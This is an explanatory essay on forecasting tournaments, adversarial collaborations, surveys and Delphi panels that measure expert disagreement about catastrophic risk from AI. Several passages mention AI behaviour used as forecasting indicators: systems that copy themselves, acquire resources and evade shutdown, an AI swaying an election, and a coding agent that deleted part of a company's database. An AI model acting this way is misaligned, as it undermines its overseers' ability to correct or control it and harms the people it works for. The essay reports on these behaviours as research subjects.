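From June to October 2022, the institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 169 participants. Of these, 89 were experts, most of whom specialized in a particular danger such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics. The other 80 were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record on short-term questions.

Each participant first made forecasts alone. They then joined a team of only experts or only superforecasters, and later a mixed team in which each side could try to persuade the other. Finally, each team read another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts. Nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers also asked participants to predict each other's answers to the long-range questions.

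*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. For an AI catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters about every danger in the tournament, and the gap was widest for AI.

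Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially moved the other in four months of argument. They find this puzzling if the participants were Bayesians patiently weighing evidence, but less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by a result soon. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts only for the long range, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The pattern in their forecasts has a more charitable explanation. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only above a certain level of ability, and that it will not reach that level within three years, may expect fairly ordinary progress for those three years and disaster within eighty.

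### What the first answers showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute scored them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of these questions were about AI progress. Three asked how well language models would do on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome of each question.

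| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad gold was 2035, and the experts' was 2030.

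The four results are evidence in the experts' favour about the pace of AI. Each one is 2 to 4 times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. The results are far from independent, since the same run of better models produced all of them, so the combined ratio is probably closer to 2 to 4 than to the 65 or so that independence would give.

But experts also expected faster change in green technology than superforecasters did, and there their forecasts were less accurate. They predicted that machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024. Superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts also expected a bigger fall in the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, but the price stayed above both groups' forecasts. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect more of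 it, and in AI they happened to be right.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical individual could not beat two simple rules, which were to assume no change and to assume that the current trend would continue. Many questions asked about rare events that did not happen, which favors such rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical participant's.

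The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range estimates to trust. But the correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the least accurate. This doesn't establish that accuracy and worry are unrelated, because only a few of the questions were about AI, and three years is a short test of forecasts that span about eighty. More questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. The experts put the probability at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%.

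### Eleven sceptics and eleven people who were worried

After the institute published the tournament's results in July 2023, readers offered explanations for the stalemate. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months was too short to discuss them alongside a dozen other questions. One participant complained that he had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

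The institute had by then run a smaller project that bears on both complaints. It was an adversarial collaboration about AI alone, held in April and May 2023. In such a collaboration, opponents must describe each other's views fairly and try to agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds. The researchers published the work in *Risk Analysis* in 2025, according to Tetlock's Wharton profile.

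Eleven participants were sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts), all of whom had put the probability of human extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven formed the "concerned" group. They were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the probability above 10%. It recruited them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the project.

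The work took eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes.

All participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or world output below a trillion dollars a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' mean, however, fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, away from the concerned group's.

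Even the drop from 25% to 20% had little to do with persuasion. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six cited how governments and the public responded to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. One had thought more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, another had moved some probability from catastrophe to a non-fatal AI takeover, and the last gave no reason.

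The project had no control group of similar people who made forecasts eight weeks apart without talking to opponents. The news may therefore account for the whole change, or it may have hidden an effect of the discussion.

The choice of participants probably also made them less likely to change their minds. The sceptics had already spent a summer and autumn in a tournament designed to persuade them, and had ended up with forecasts below 1%. The concerned participants were chosen partly because others had recommended them as able to present the concerned view clearly, which tends to select advocates. Nobody in the project held a middle position. The project therefore shows what happens when committed opponents meet, but not how an undecided official would react to hearing both sides.

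Adversarial collaborations elsewhere have moved people somewhat more. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. But some of these scholars had run new studies together, while the AI participants could draw only on each other's arguments and newspapers.

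### Whether they understood each other

One of the institute's four hypotheses about why people disagree was that the two sides had not engaged enough to understand each other. The project gives moderate evidence against this. In a survey at the end, both groups listed the best arguments on each side, and the lists mostly matched. Concerned participants could explain that killing everyone is hard and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical, while sceptics could explain that nobody yet knows how to align AI systems and that competition makes developers careless.

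A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that when the sceptics described the concerned group's view, they left out the first claim on that group's own list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. This claim mirrors the sceptics' own leading argument, that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out.

The two arguments have the same form but give very different answers. Suppose extinction requires six independent steps, each with a 50% chance. The probability of extinction is then 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. Now suppose survival requires six independent successes, each 90% likely. The probability of survival is then 0.9⁶, or 53%, which leaves a 47% chance of disaster. Both calculations are correct, but the result depends on which outcome a person treats as needing explanation. A participant could repeat the other side's list correctly without ever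 having done the calculation from that side's starting point.

Rosenberg and colleagues concede that there may be a deeper understanding than being able to summarise a view, and that it may take longer to develop. Some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them, although most on both sides were satisfied with their opponents.

### How to score a crux

Another hypothesis was that the groups had different expectations for the next few years. If so, the answers to some short-range questions should bring their views closer together. *Improving judgments of existential risk* had warned that forecasting near-term events helps only if they are precursors of the disaster, so the institute needed a way to tell which questions were useful.

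Participants and staff produced about 250 ideas. The researchers chose 33 questions from these that would resolve by 2030, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. They also chose four questions for about an hour's work each, including one on economic growth that runs to 2070. Participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and what probability they would give to catastrophe after a "yes". The researchers calculated the probability after a "no" from the rule that a person's present estimate must equal the average of their possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each one is.

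Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens, she will raise her estimate to 28%. If it doesn't, she must lower it to 15.7% to stay consistent.

The question's score, called the value of information, is the amount by which Alice expects her uncertainty to fall. For a probability p, uncertainty is

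−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is zero at 0% and 100% and highest at 50%. With logarithms to base 10, Alice's uncertainty is now 0.2173. A yes would raise it to 0.2575, because 28% is closer to an even chance, and a no would lower it to 0.1888. On average it will be

0.35 × 0.2575 + 0.65 × 0.1888 = 0.2128,

which is 0.0045 less than now. A crystal ball that told Alice whether the catastrophe will happen would remove the whole 0.2173, so her question is worth about 2% of a crystal ball.

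That was a good score for this project. The indicator that persons A and B watched, which has a likelihood ratio of 4, would be worth about 27% of a crystal ball to A and 15% to B. Alice's indicator has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6.

A question can also score zero, if neither answer would change the forecaster's estimate of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, the project's public code and data, includes an example. A sceptic with the alias Eve sees a 15% chance of a cyberattack that kills or injures at least a hundred people before 2030. The attack might matter for other reasons, but her estimate of AI catastrophe would be 3% whether or not it happened.

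The companion measure, the value of discrimination, is how much closer two people can expect their forecasts to be once they know the answer to a question. Blake, a sceptic, puts the risk at 0.20%, and Yael, a concerned participant, puts it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. Their question is whether METR (then called ARC Evals), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that the best systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. If the answer is yes, Yael would go to 30.5% and Blake to 0.22%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If it is no, Yael would go to 19.4% and Blake would barely move, narrowing the gap to 19 points.

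Blake gives a yes 15% and Yael gives it 31.5%. The researchers combine these into 22.2% by taking the geometric mean of the odds. Weighted in this way, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, or one point less than today. (The report prints 21.48. That figure seems to come from applying 5.35%, the reduction on its logarithmic scale, to the gap in percentage points.)

### What the indicators for 2030 could explain

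The METR question was the best in the set for reducing disagreement. The institute compared all 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, and for 49 of them, some version of this question was expected to narrow the disagreement most. Even so, it would remove only about 5% of the disagreement for the median pair. The institute concluded that indicators resolving by 2030 explain little of the disagreement about 2100.

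The table gives the groups' median answers for seven of the questions. Their estimates at the start were 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of it: concerned | Chance of it: sceptics | Catastrophe if it happens: concerned | Catastrophe if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
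| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| An AI intentionally sways a democratic election on its own | 2% | 0.3% | 20% | 1% |
| The US government requires tests before deployment | 80% | 10% | 21% | 0.1% |

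Most questions that mattered to one group did not matter to the other. A theoretical solution to alignment would lower the median concerned participant's forecast to 2%, while the median sceptic's would not change. Sceptics wanted to see real events, such as an AI seeking power or a new technology able to kill everyone.

The median person on either side expected to learn nothing about catastrophic risk from several popular topics, including whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year and whether AI would become a partisan issue. The groups were 70 percentage points apart on the likelihood of compulsory testing, but they agreed that knowing whether it happened wouldn't change their forecasts of catastrophe. A testing law can make AI safer, but its passage can also be a sign that AI has frightened people, so the two effects on the forecasts may cancel out.

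Even on the METR question, the concerned participants disagreed about what a yes would mean. Some would be more worried because dangerous AI had arrived early, while others would be reassured that the evaluators had caught it. A no is easier to interpret, and would lower the concerned group's median to 22.8%. Most of the expected convergence comes from a no, which would make the concerned group slightly less worried and leave the sceptics' views unchanged.

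These numbers are rough. The METR question appeared in both the ten-minute and the one-hour format, with almost the same wording, but the concerned group's median chance of a yes was 40% in the first and 25% in the second. With so few participants, the researchers could not reliably tell whether most questions belonged above or below their neighbours in the ranking. They report that the median participant's own best question was worth about 5% of a crystal ball in the concerned group and nearly 10% among the sceptics. These figures probably overstate the questions' value, because the highest of more than thirty quick estimates tends to be one that was too high by chance.

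It also wasn't always clear what would count as a yes. A sceptic called James pointed out that a system might have all three abilities in a very weak form. A reader on LessWrong, where the Forecasting Research Institute also posted its summary, objected that one of the criteria was much harder to meet than the rest and would take a human team of engineers. Two people who agreed on the question in 2023 could therefore still disagree in 2030 about whether the criteria had been met.

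### Why one question rarely brings opponents together

There is also a mathematical reason why no question did better. By Yael's own figures, the METR question should not narrow the gap on average. She sees a 31.5% chance that the gap grows to 30.3 points and a 68.5% chance that it shrinks to 19.2, and the weighted average is 22.7, the same as today. By Blake's figures, the gap should shrink by an average of 1.8 points, because he thinks the reassuring answer is more likely than Yael does. The expected convergence of one point comes entirely from giving some weight to Blake's odds.

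This holds in general because of the rule on foreseeable revisions. If two people agree on how likely the indicator is, the average difference between them after they learn the result must equal their present difference, so they cannot expect it to bring them closer in percentage points. They can expect a question to do so only if they disagree about its likely answer. The Forecasting Research Institute makes the related point in its summary that if a single question could remove much of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

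The sceptics' low estimates also limit the score. Because of the limit on tenfold rises that Carlsmith described, sceptics must think that any event that would greatly alarm them is unlikely. The median sceptic would become ten times as worried if METR found those abilities, but saw only a 1% chance of that by 2030. The researchers call such events red flags, which score badly as cruxes but are still worth watching for.

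So the figure of 5% understates how much a surprise could change people's minds, but the last two columns of the table also support the conclusion. They show what people expected to believe after each event, and the groups remain far apart in every row. After the most alarming finding METR could make, the medians would be 25% and 1%. The project did not ask about combinations of events, and several surprises together might have a larger effect.

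All these answers also date from a few weeks after GPT-4's release. An AI reached the Olympiad's gold standard two years later, well before either group in the tournament had expected, so participants would probably give different odds today. Because the scores depend on those odds, the ranking of the questions may have changed too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the institute's current three-year panel, which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. The panel will show whether estimates change, but it does not have opponents debate each other.

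### Closer over a thousand years

The groups also had different expectations for the long term, as the third hypothesis proposed. Both groups expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, with the median sceptic giving this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Three sceptics answered "never".

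The sceptics explained this gap of centuries by saying that a long tail of important jobs would still need people, as with self-driving cars. They also expected slow progress in robotics, without which a clever machine would have little physical power. They gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI but not deploy it widely, because of cost or a collective decision, while the concerned group gave a 4% chance.

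At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and average life satisfaction falling below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these first happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in this period | 60% | 70% |

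The columns need not add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median. The two groups' forecasts are close over the whole thousand years, with the concerned group putting the chance of at least one of these outcomes at 40% and the sceptics putting it at 30%.

Both the period and the list of outcomes changed here. For an existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final estimate was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the wider list, it was less than five times as high by 2100 and 1.3 times as high over a thousand years. Most of the narrowing in the ratio therefore came from the wider list. In percentage points, however, the wider list increased the gap for 2100 from about 20 to 27, and the longer period then reduced it to 10.

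It is unclear how much weight a forecast for the year 3023 deserves. Rosenberg and colleagues say that most evidence of forecasting skill covers periods of up to two years, and many participants stressed how little they knew. Two people who have no idea what will happen in the next millennium may both say 30 or 40%, but they would agree on little beyond the number. Still, the answers show that the sceptics were not simply complacent about AI. One of them wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that the policy response should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%. Those figures are close to the two groups' medians for that event by 2100 (1% and 32%).

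The timing still affects what they would support. A person who expects most of the trouble after 2200 has a reason to build lasting institutions, but less reason to want an emergency halt.

The groups were further apart on the longer-range question of whether world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The concerned group put the probability at 15 to 75%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1 to 11.2%. This was the most informative question for the concerned group, but its members disagreed about what such growth would mean. Five thought it would make catastrophe more likely, since it would show how powerful AI had become, and six thought it would make catastrophe less likely, since people would evidently have kept the AI under control. Debating whether AI will cause explosive growth may thus do little to settle whether AI is dangerous.

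### Whose minds would have to change

The fourth hypothesis was that the disagreement about AI stems from broader differences in worldview. The sceptics tended to start from the idea that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted were much use for predicting the future.

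Readers of the online summary argued about this last difference. One said we shouldn't call it a difference in worldview until we know whether the concerned group also trusts long arguments on other subjects, because trusting them only on AI may be special pleading. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because the past can't provide the evidence. The first reader accepted that but thought it didn't help, since long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong. The institute would like to bring together similar pairs of opponents on a topic other than AI, which seems the right test.

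The groups also differed in whom they trusted. For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk to 1% if the median superforecaster's estimate reached 5%. If three of five well-known alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would lower theirs to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change theirs. One sceptic said these researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so if they couldn't convince him now, he saw little reason to follow them later.

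Following one's peers can be reasonable, because a respected colleague who changes their mind has probably learned something. But if each superforecaster waits for the group's median forecast to change before changing their own, the median stays the same, and everyone takes this as a sign that nothing has happened.

### Trees of questions

The collaboration scored each question separately, although the events are connected. If METR finds a system that can copy itself, for example, it is also more likely that AI writes and deploys other AI. The institute's third project arranged questions in a conditional tree, where the answer to one question determines which question comes next.

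Here is an invented tree for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. The first question is whether evaluators will find by 2028 that an AI system can copy itself and evade shutdown. This person thinks a yes is 40% likely, and would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 29% after a yes and lower it to 14% after a no. After a yes, the next question might be whether governments respond by halting the deployment of such systems. Suppose the person gives a halt a 50% chance, and would put catastrophe at 18% with a halt and 40% without one. The average is 29%, which must match their estimate after a yes. After a no, the question about a halt is hardly worth asking, and another should take its place. The tree removes some of the confusion about regulation, because we already know what the government is responding to.

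To find such questions, a 2024 study by Tegan McCaslin and colleagues used structured interviews to ask 21 AI experts and three superforecasters which events would substantially change their view of the risk. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts, from which the researchers calculated each question's value of information about extinction by 2100. The average interview question resolving in 2030 was about nine times as informative as the most active AI questions on two public forecasting sites.

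That is a large improvement, but on a low standard, because people on forecasting sites choose questions that are topical or fun to follow, not ones designed to assess whether AI will cause human extinction. Most of the questions in this test came from AI experts, who described what would change an expert's mind, but superforecasters scored them. The adversarial collaboration had found that the two groups care about different things, so a question that scored poorly could still be a good one for the experts.

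## Surveys, interviews and Delphi panels of AI experts

Few experts can spend weeks on an adversarial collaboration. Surveys and interviews take less time and can reach more experts, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't. For the 2025 survey, Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 replied. Most of the people he emailed had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

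### Concerned about a risk they call overstated

About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). 78% (77% in the paper's table) thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. These shares add up to about 120%, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a person can want researchers to work on a risk that most people exaggerate.

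The call for concern was the most popular of the nine statements, partly because agreeing with it commits respondents to so little. Safety researchers gave it an average of 4.71 and industry respondents gave it 3.71. The two groups differed more on whether the risks are overstated, with averages of 1.57 and 3.57.

The low response rate affects some of these results more than others. If people who think researchers should be concerned were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be about 63% instead of 77%, which is still a clear majority. But if people who don't think the risks are overstated were twice as likely to reply, the true share who think the risks are overstated would be 60% instead of 43%, making them the majority.

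Field also found that people who thought future AIs will be tools without goals of their own were more likely to think that we can always turn them off and that the risks are overstated. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view. In the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view, advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and researchers should worry about catastrophe. People with the first view tended to want AGI sooner.

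These are clusters of statements, not of people. Field linked two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many respondents must therefore have held a mixture of the two views.

### Whether unfamiliarity explains low concern

Respondents also said how well they knew eight technical terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but that is the share who knew at least a fair amount about it.) Another was "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the people who knew that term well or fairly well, 15% agreed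 that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but the evidence is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. It correlated at only 0.09 with the belief that researchers should be concerned, so this widely shared concern hardly depends on knowing the term.

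However, respondents in the same survey who knew more about Markov random fields, a specialised tool of statistical modelling, were more likely to say that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about (a correlation of 0.28). This could suggest that worried people haven't learned enough machine learning, just as the first pattern could suggest that sceptics haven't read enough about safety.

The link between unfamiliarity and low concern has at least three possible explanations. People may become worried as they learn the arguments, people who are already worried may read the literature, or people may join a community and pick up its vocabulary and opinions together.

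The survey is weak evidence against the first explanation. Each respondent read a short passage, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI, and then rated the statements again. Their ratings hardly changed, whichever passage they read. A few minutes of reading teaches people little about a field, but the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had much more time, and their opinions barely changed either.

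Selection alone could produce most of the correlation. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which presumably attracts people who are already concerned. The safety researchers' agreement that the risks are overstated was about 1.7 points lower than everyone else's. If they also scored two points higher on familiarity with instrumental convergence, that difference would produce a correlation of nearly −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference among the other nine-tenths of the sample. Separating selection from an effect of familiarity would require following the same people over several years, or offering a proper course to a randomly chosen half of them.

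### What researchers can say at work

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) provides evidence for the third explanation from interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

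Researchers at the companies said their colleagues regularly discussed AI systems that improve AI, and that their leaders encouraged it. One PhD student said that anyone in a university who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor explained that academics see criticism as a sign of knowledge. Each group's workplace therefore rewards its opinion, and academics' low concern may be as much a product of their surroundings as safety researchers' high concern.

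But the interviewees also had other explanations. Company researchers said they had learned from watching sceptical arguments fail one after another as their own systems improved. Some interviewees pointed to a selection effect, saying that firm believers leave universities for the companies. Sceptics pointed out that a company that needs investors has a reason to exaggerate what its systems will do.

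### A shared picture of the early stages

The interviews were mainly about automating AI research, or using AI systems to do the research and engineering that improves AI systems. Twenty of the 25 interviewees named this among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, found in 18 transcripts, was that faster AI progress would make every other AI danger arrive sooner or grow larger.

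The 80% figure comes from a very unusual group. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 took part. Seven were found through searches for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement", eight through related conference workshops, and ten through personal recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts made through a training programme for AI safety researchers. The interviewers asked participants to recommend people who disagreed with them, but most of the 25 already thought the subject was worth their time. The reasons they gave are therefore more useful than the percentage.

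Seventeen experts described much the same early stages. First, AI tools speed up programming while people check the work. Then AI systems take over whole parts of a project and people set the direction. Finally, the systems run complete cycles of research, and the remaining people slow them down.

The participants disagreed about how hard the last step would be. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to it, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from knowing which research is worth doing, and often expected the second to be harder for AI. A PhD student argued that AI models tend to learn what is typical, while great ideas are rare and hard even for experts to recognise. A company researcher thought the key step was for a model to judge its own answers, after which he expected the shortage of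 human time to stop holding back progress.

The interviewers also asked what evidence would change people's minds. Several named the time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete. A professor wanted to see 10,000 lines of correct code in one go. A researcher at a nonprofit would take notice if an AI system trained a medium-sized language model almost unaided, even if it couldn't do so reliably. Someone at a large technology company wanted to see models get better at judging research ideas in fields they had not been trained on.

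These choices reflect the disagreement about the last step. Someone who thinks the hard part is doing the work will learn a lot from longer tasks and programs, while someone who thinks it is choosing the work could watch progress on both for years and learn little about the last step.

Outsiders may not be able to make the measurements. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep such systems for their own use, and only a fifth expected a public release. If companies did so, public tests would lag behind those systems. One forecasting researcher said he would treat such secrecy as an indicator that progress was about to speed up.

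### Red lines or reporting

The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response from AI developers or governments if a system crosses it. Participants disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems with them.

A red line is seldom both easy to check and close to the real danger. Anyone can verify a score on a coding test, but a system might reach that score and still be unable to improve itself. "Autonomous self-improvement" is closer to the danger, but people could argue for months about whether it had happened, since AI tools already help to write the software that trains AI. Participants also doubted that anyone could enforce a red line without intrusive surveillance. One thought that a line would block useful work if set too early and be useless if set too late.

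Field and colleagues write in their abstract that almost all participants favoured measures based on transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far a company has automated its research. In the detailed results, five clearly preferred such measures to fixed thresholds. Support for reporting therefore seems to have been broad, while a definite preference for reporting over red lines was less common. (The counts are approximate in any case. One author identified the themes alone, and an AI model sorted the participants' positions for the charts.)

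Reporting is understandably more popular than setting thresholds in advance, because a duty to report leaves the response open. The drawback is that when a worrying report arrives, people have to negotiate the response with a product launch at stake. A company researcher predicted that any threshold set now would look "pretty silly" by the time AI reached it. That may be true, but people who had merely got used to a danger would also call the threshold silly.

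### Three rounds and a test of consensus

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) sought the views of a much larger panel for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, using the Delphi method of repeated, anonymous rounds. They asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, from discrimination to AI-assisted weapons. The experts rated how vulnerable different groups and industries are to each risk, and how responsible each group is for dealing with it. They also estimated how severe the harm would be over the next five years.

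The first round took place in September 2025. In October the experts saw charts of everyone's ratings, the written comments, and summaries of those comments (some written by AI), and could then change their answers. They did the same in November. The survey form already contained each person's previous answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged. 214 people (79%) completed all three rounds.

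Saeri and colleagues recruited experts in four ways and could track responses to two of them, direct invitations and referrals by other participants. Of the 826 people invited in these ways, 163 (about 20%) took part. The other participants came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of specialists per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject.

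In the study's main text, ratings of vulnerability and responsibility count as a consensus if at least 90% are within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% are exactly on it. The supplement gives the second threshold as 50%, and the chart notes omit it. Suppose 55 of 100 experts choose 4, 20 choose 3, 20 choose 5 and 5 choose 2. The median is 4, with 95% of the ratings within a point of it and 55% exactly on it. This is a consensus under the rules in the supplement and chart notes, but not under the one in the main text.

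The experts agreed most about extreme cases. When the median rating for a group was "extremely vulnerable", the answers met the test 81% of the time, compared with 14% when it was "moderately vulnerable". They generally agreed that AI users and the public are highly vulnerable, and that the developers of general-purpose AI and the bodies that regulate it are highly responsible. Part of this pattern comes from the scale, which stops at 5, so people who think a group is very vulnerable and those who think it is desperately vulnerable give the same answer.

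The experts agreed much less about priorities. Each could choose up to three of the 24 risks as their greatest concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, was picked by 26.8% of experts. If they had chosen at random, each risk would have been picked by at most 12.5% on average.

### Why the probabilities had no consensus test

To rate severity, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, rather than choosing one point on a scale. Saeri and colleagues decided that the consensus test did not suit such answers. Suppose one expert puts all 100 points on level 3, while another puts 50 on level 1 and 50 on level 5. Both have an average severity of 3, so a test based on averages would find perfect agreement, even though the second expert sees an even chance of catastrophe and the first sees none.

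The test would have hidden the disagreement that matters most for catastrophic risk. Saeri and colleagues could have applied a different test to the probability of catastrophe alone, or printed the range of answers next to each average. Without such a step, readers may mistake the averages for a consensus. In the best-known result, the experts' average estimates gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments took no additional measures. Few of the experts may hold exactly those views.

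The published intervals allow a rough estimate of how far apart the experts were. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the average probability of catastrophe was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9 to 26.4%. This interval shows how precisely the study measured the average, and it would be narrow for any large group, however much its members disagreed. It spans about four standard errors, so one standard error is about 2.4 points. Multiplying that by the square root of the number of respondents gives the standard deviation of individual answers. About 120 experts claimed knowledge of this risk. If 100 of them answered, the standard deviation was about 24 points, which is larger than the average. Probably many of them gave low figures and a minority gave very high ones. Saeri and colleagues confirm that the experts "diverge sharply" on the probability of catastrophe.

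Some of this disagreement was about what counts as a catastrophe. The definition included more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or the global collapse of democracy. One expert noted that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year each lost their jobs for a year, the losses would reach the threshold for a catastrophe even if society was flourishing. Another argued that scams using AI had already passed it. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament used a much stricter definition, about 800 million deaths, and put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 to 0.35%.

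### Persuaded or outnumbered

Saeri and colleagues do not report how far the ratings moved between rounds, so it is unclear how much of the final agreement existed at the start. Some of it could have appeared without anyone changing their mind, because the remaining answers would look more alike if the 58 people who missed a round included many dissenters.

The experts' comments show that some did change their minds. One had rated schools and universities "minimally vulnerable" to the risks of many AI systems interacting, but moved to "highly vulnerable" after reading what others had written. The expert reasoned that students, teachers and administrators all use AI tools, that institutions vary widely in how well they can supervise these tools, and that one system's mistakes can spread to the others. Another expert raised a rating of AI developers' vulnerability to misinformation because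 of the risk of lawsuits, but still rejected the majority's view of the public's vulnerability.

Other experts kept their original ratings. One maintained that regulators have little responsibility for AI-assisted fraud because their job is to make other people deal with it, and compared the majority view to blaming judges for crime. Another wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating".

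The comments also showed the dispute between Field's two clusters. A summary reported that some experts thought AI has no goals of its own. One participant replied by citing a coding system that had deleted part of a company's database while working through a list of tasks. The participant was willing to call this a conflict between the AI's goal and a human one, wherever the AI's goal came from. If the sceptics accepted this usage, part of the dispute would turn out to be about the word "goal", and they could go on to discuss how much damage such a system might do.

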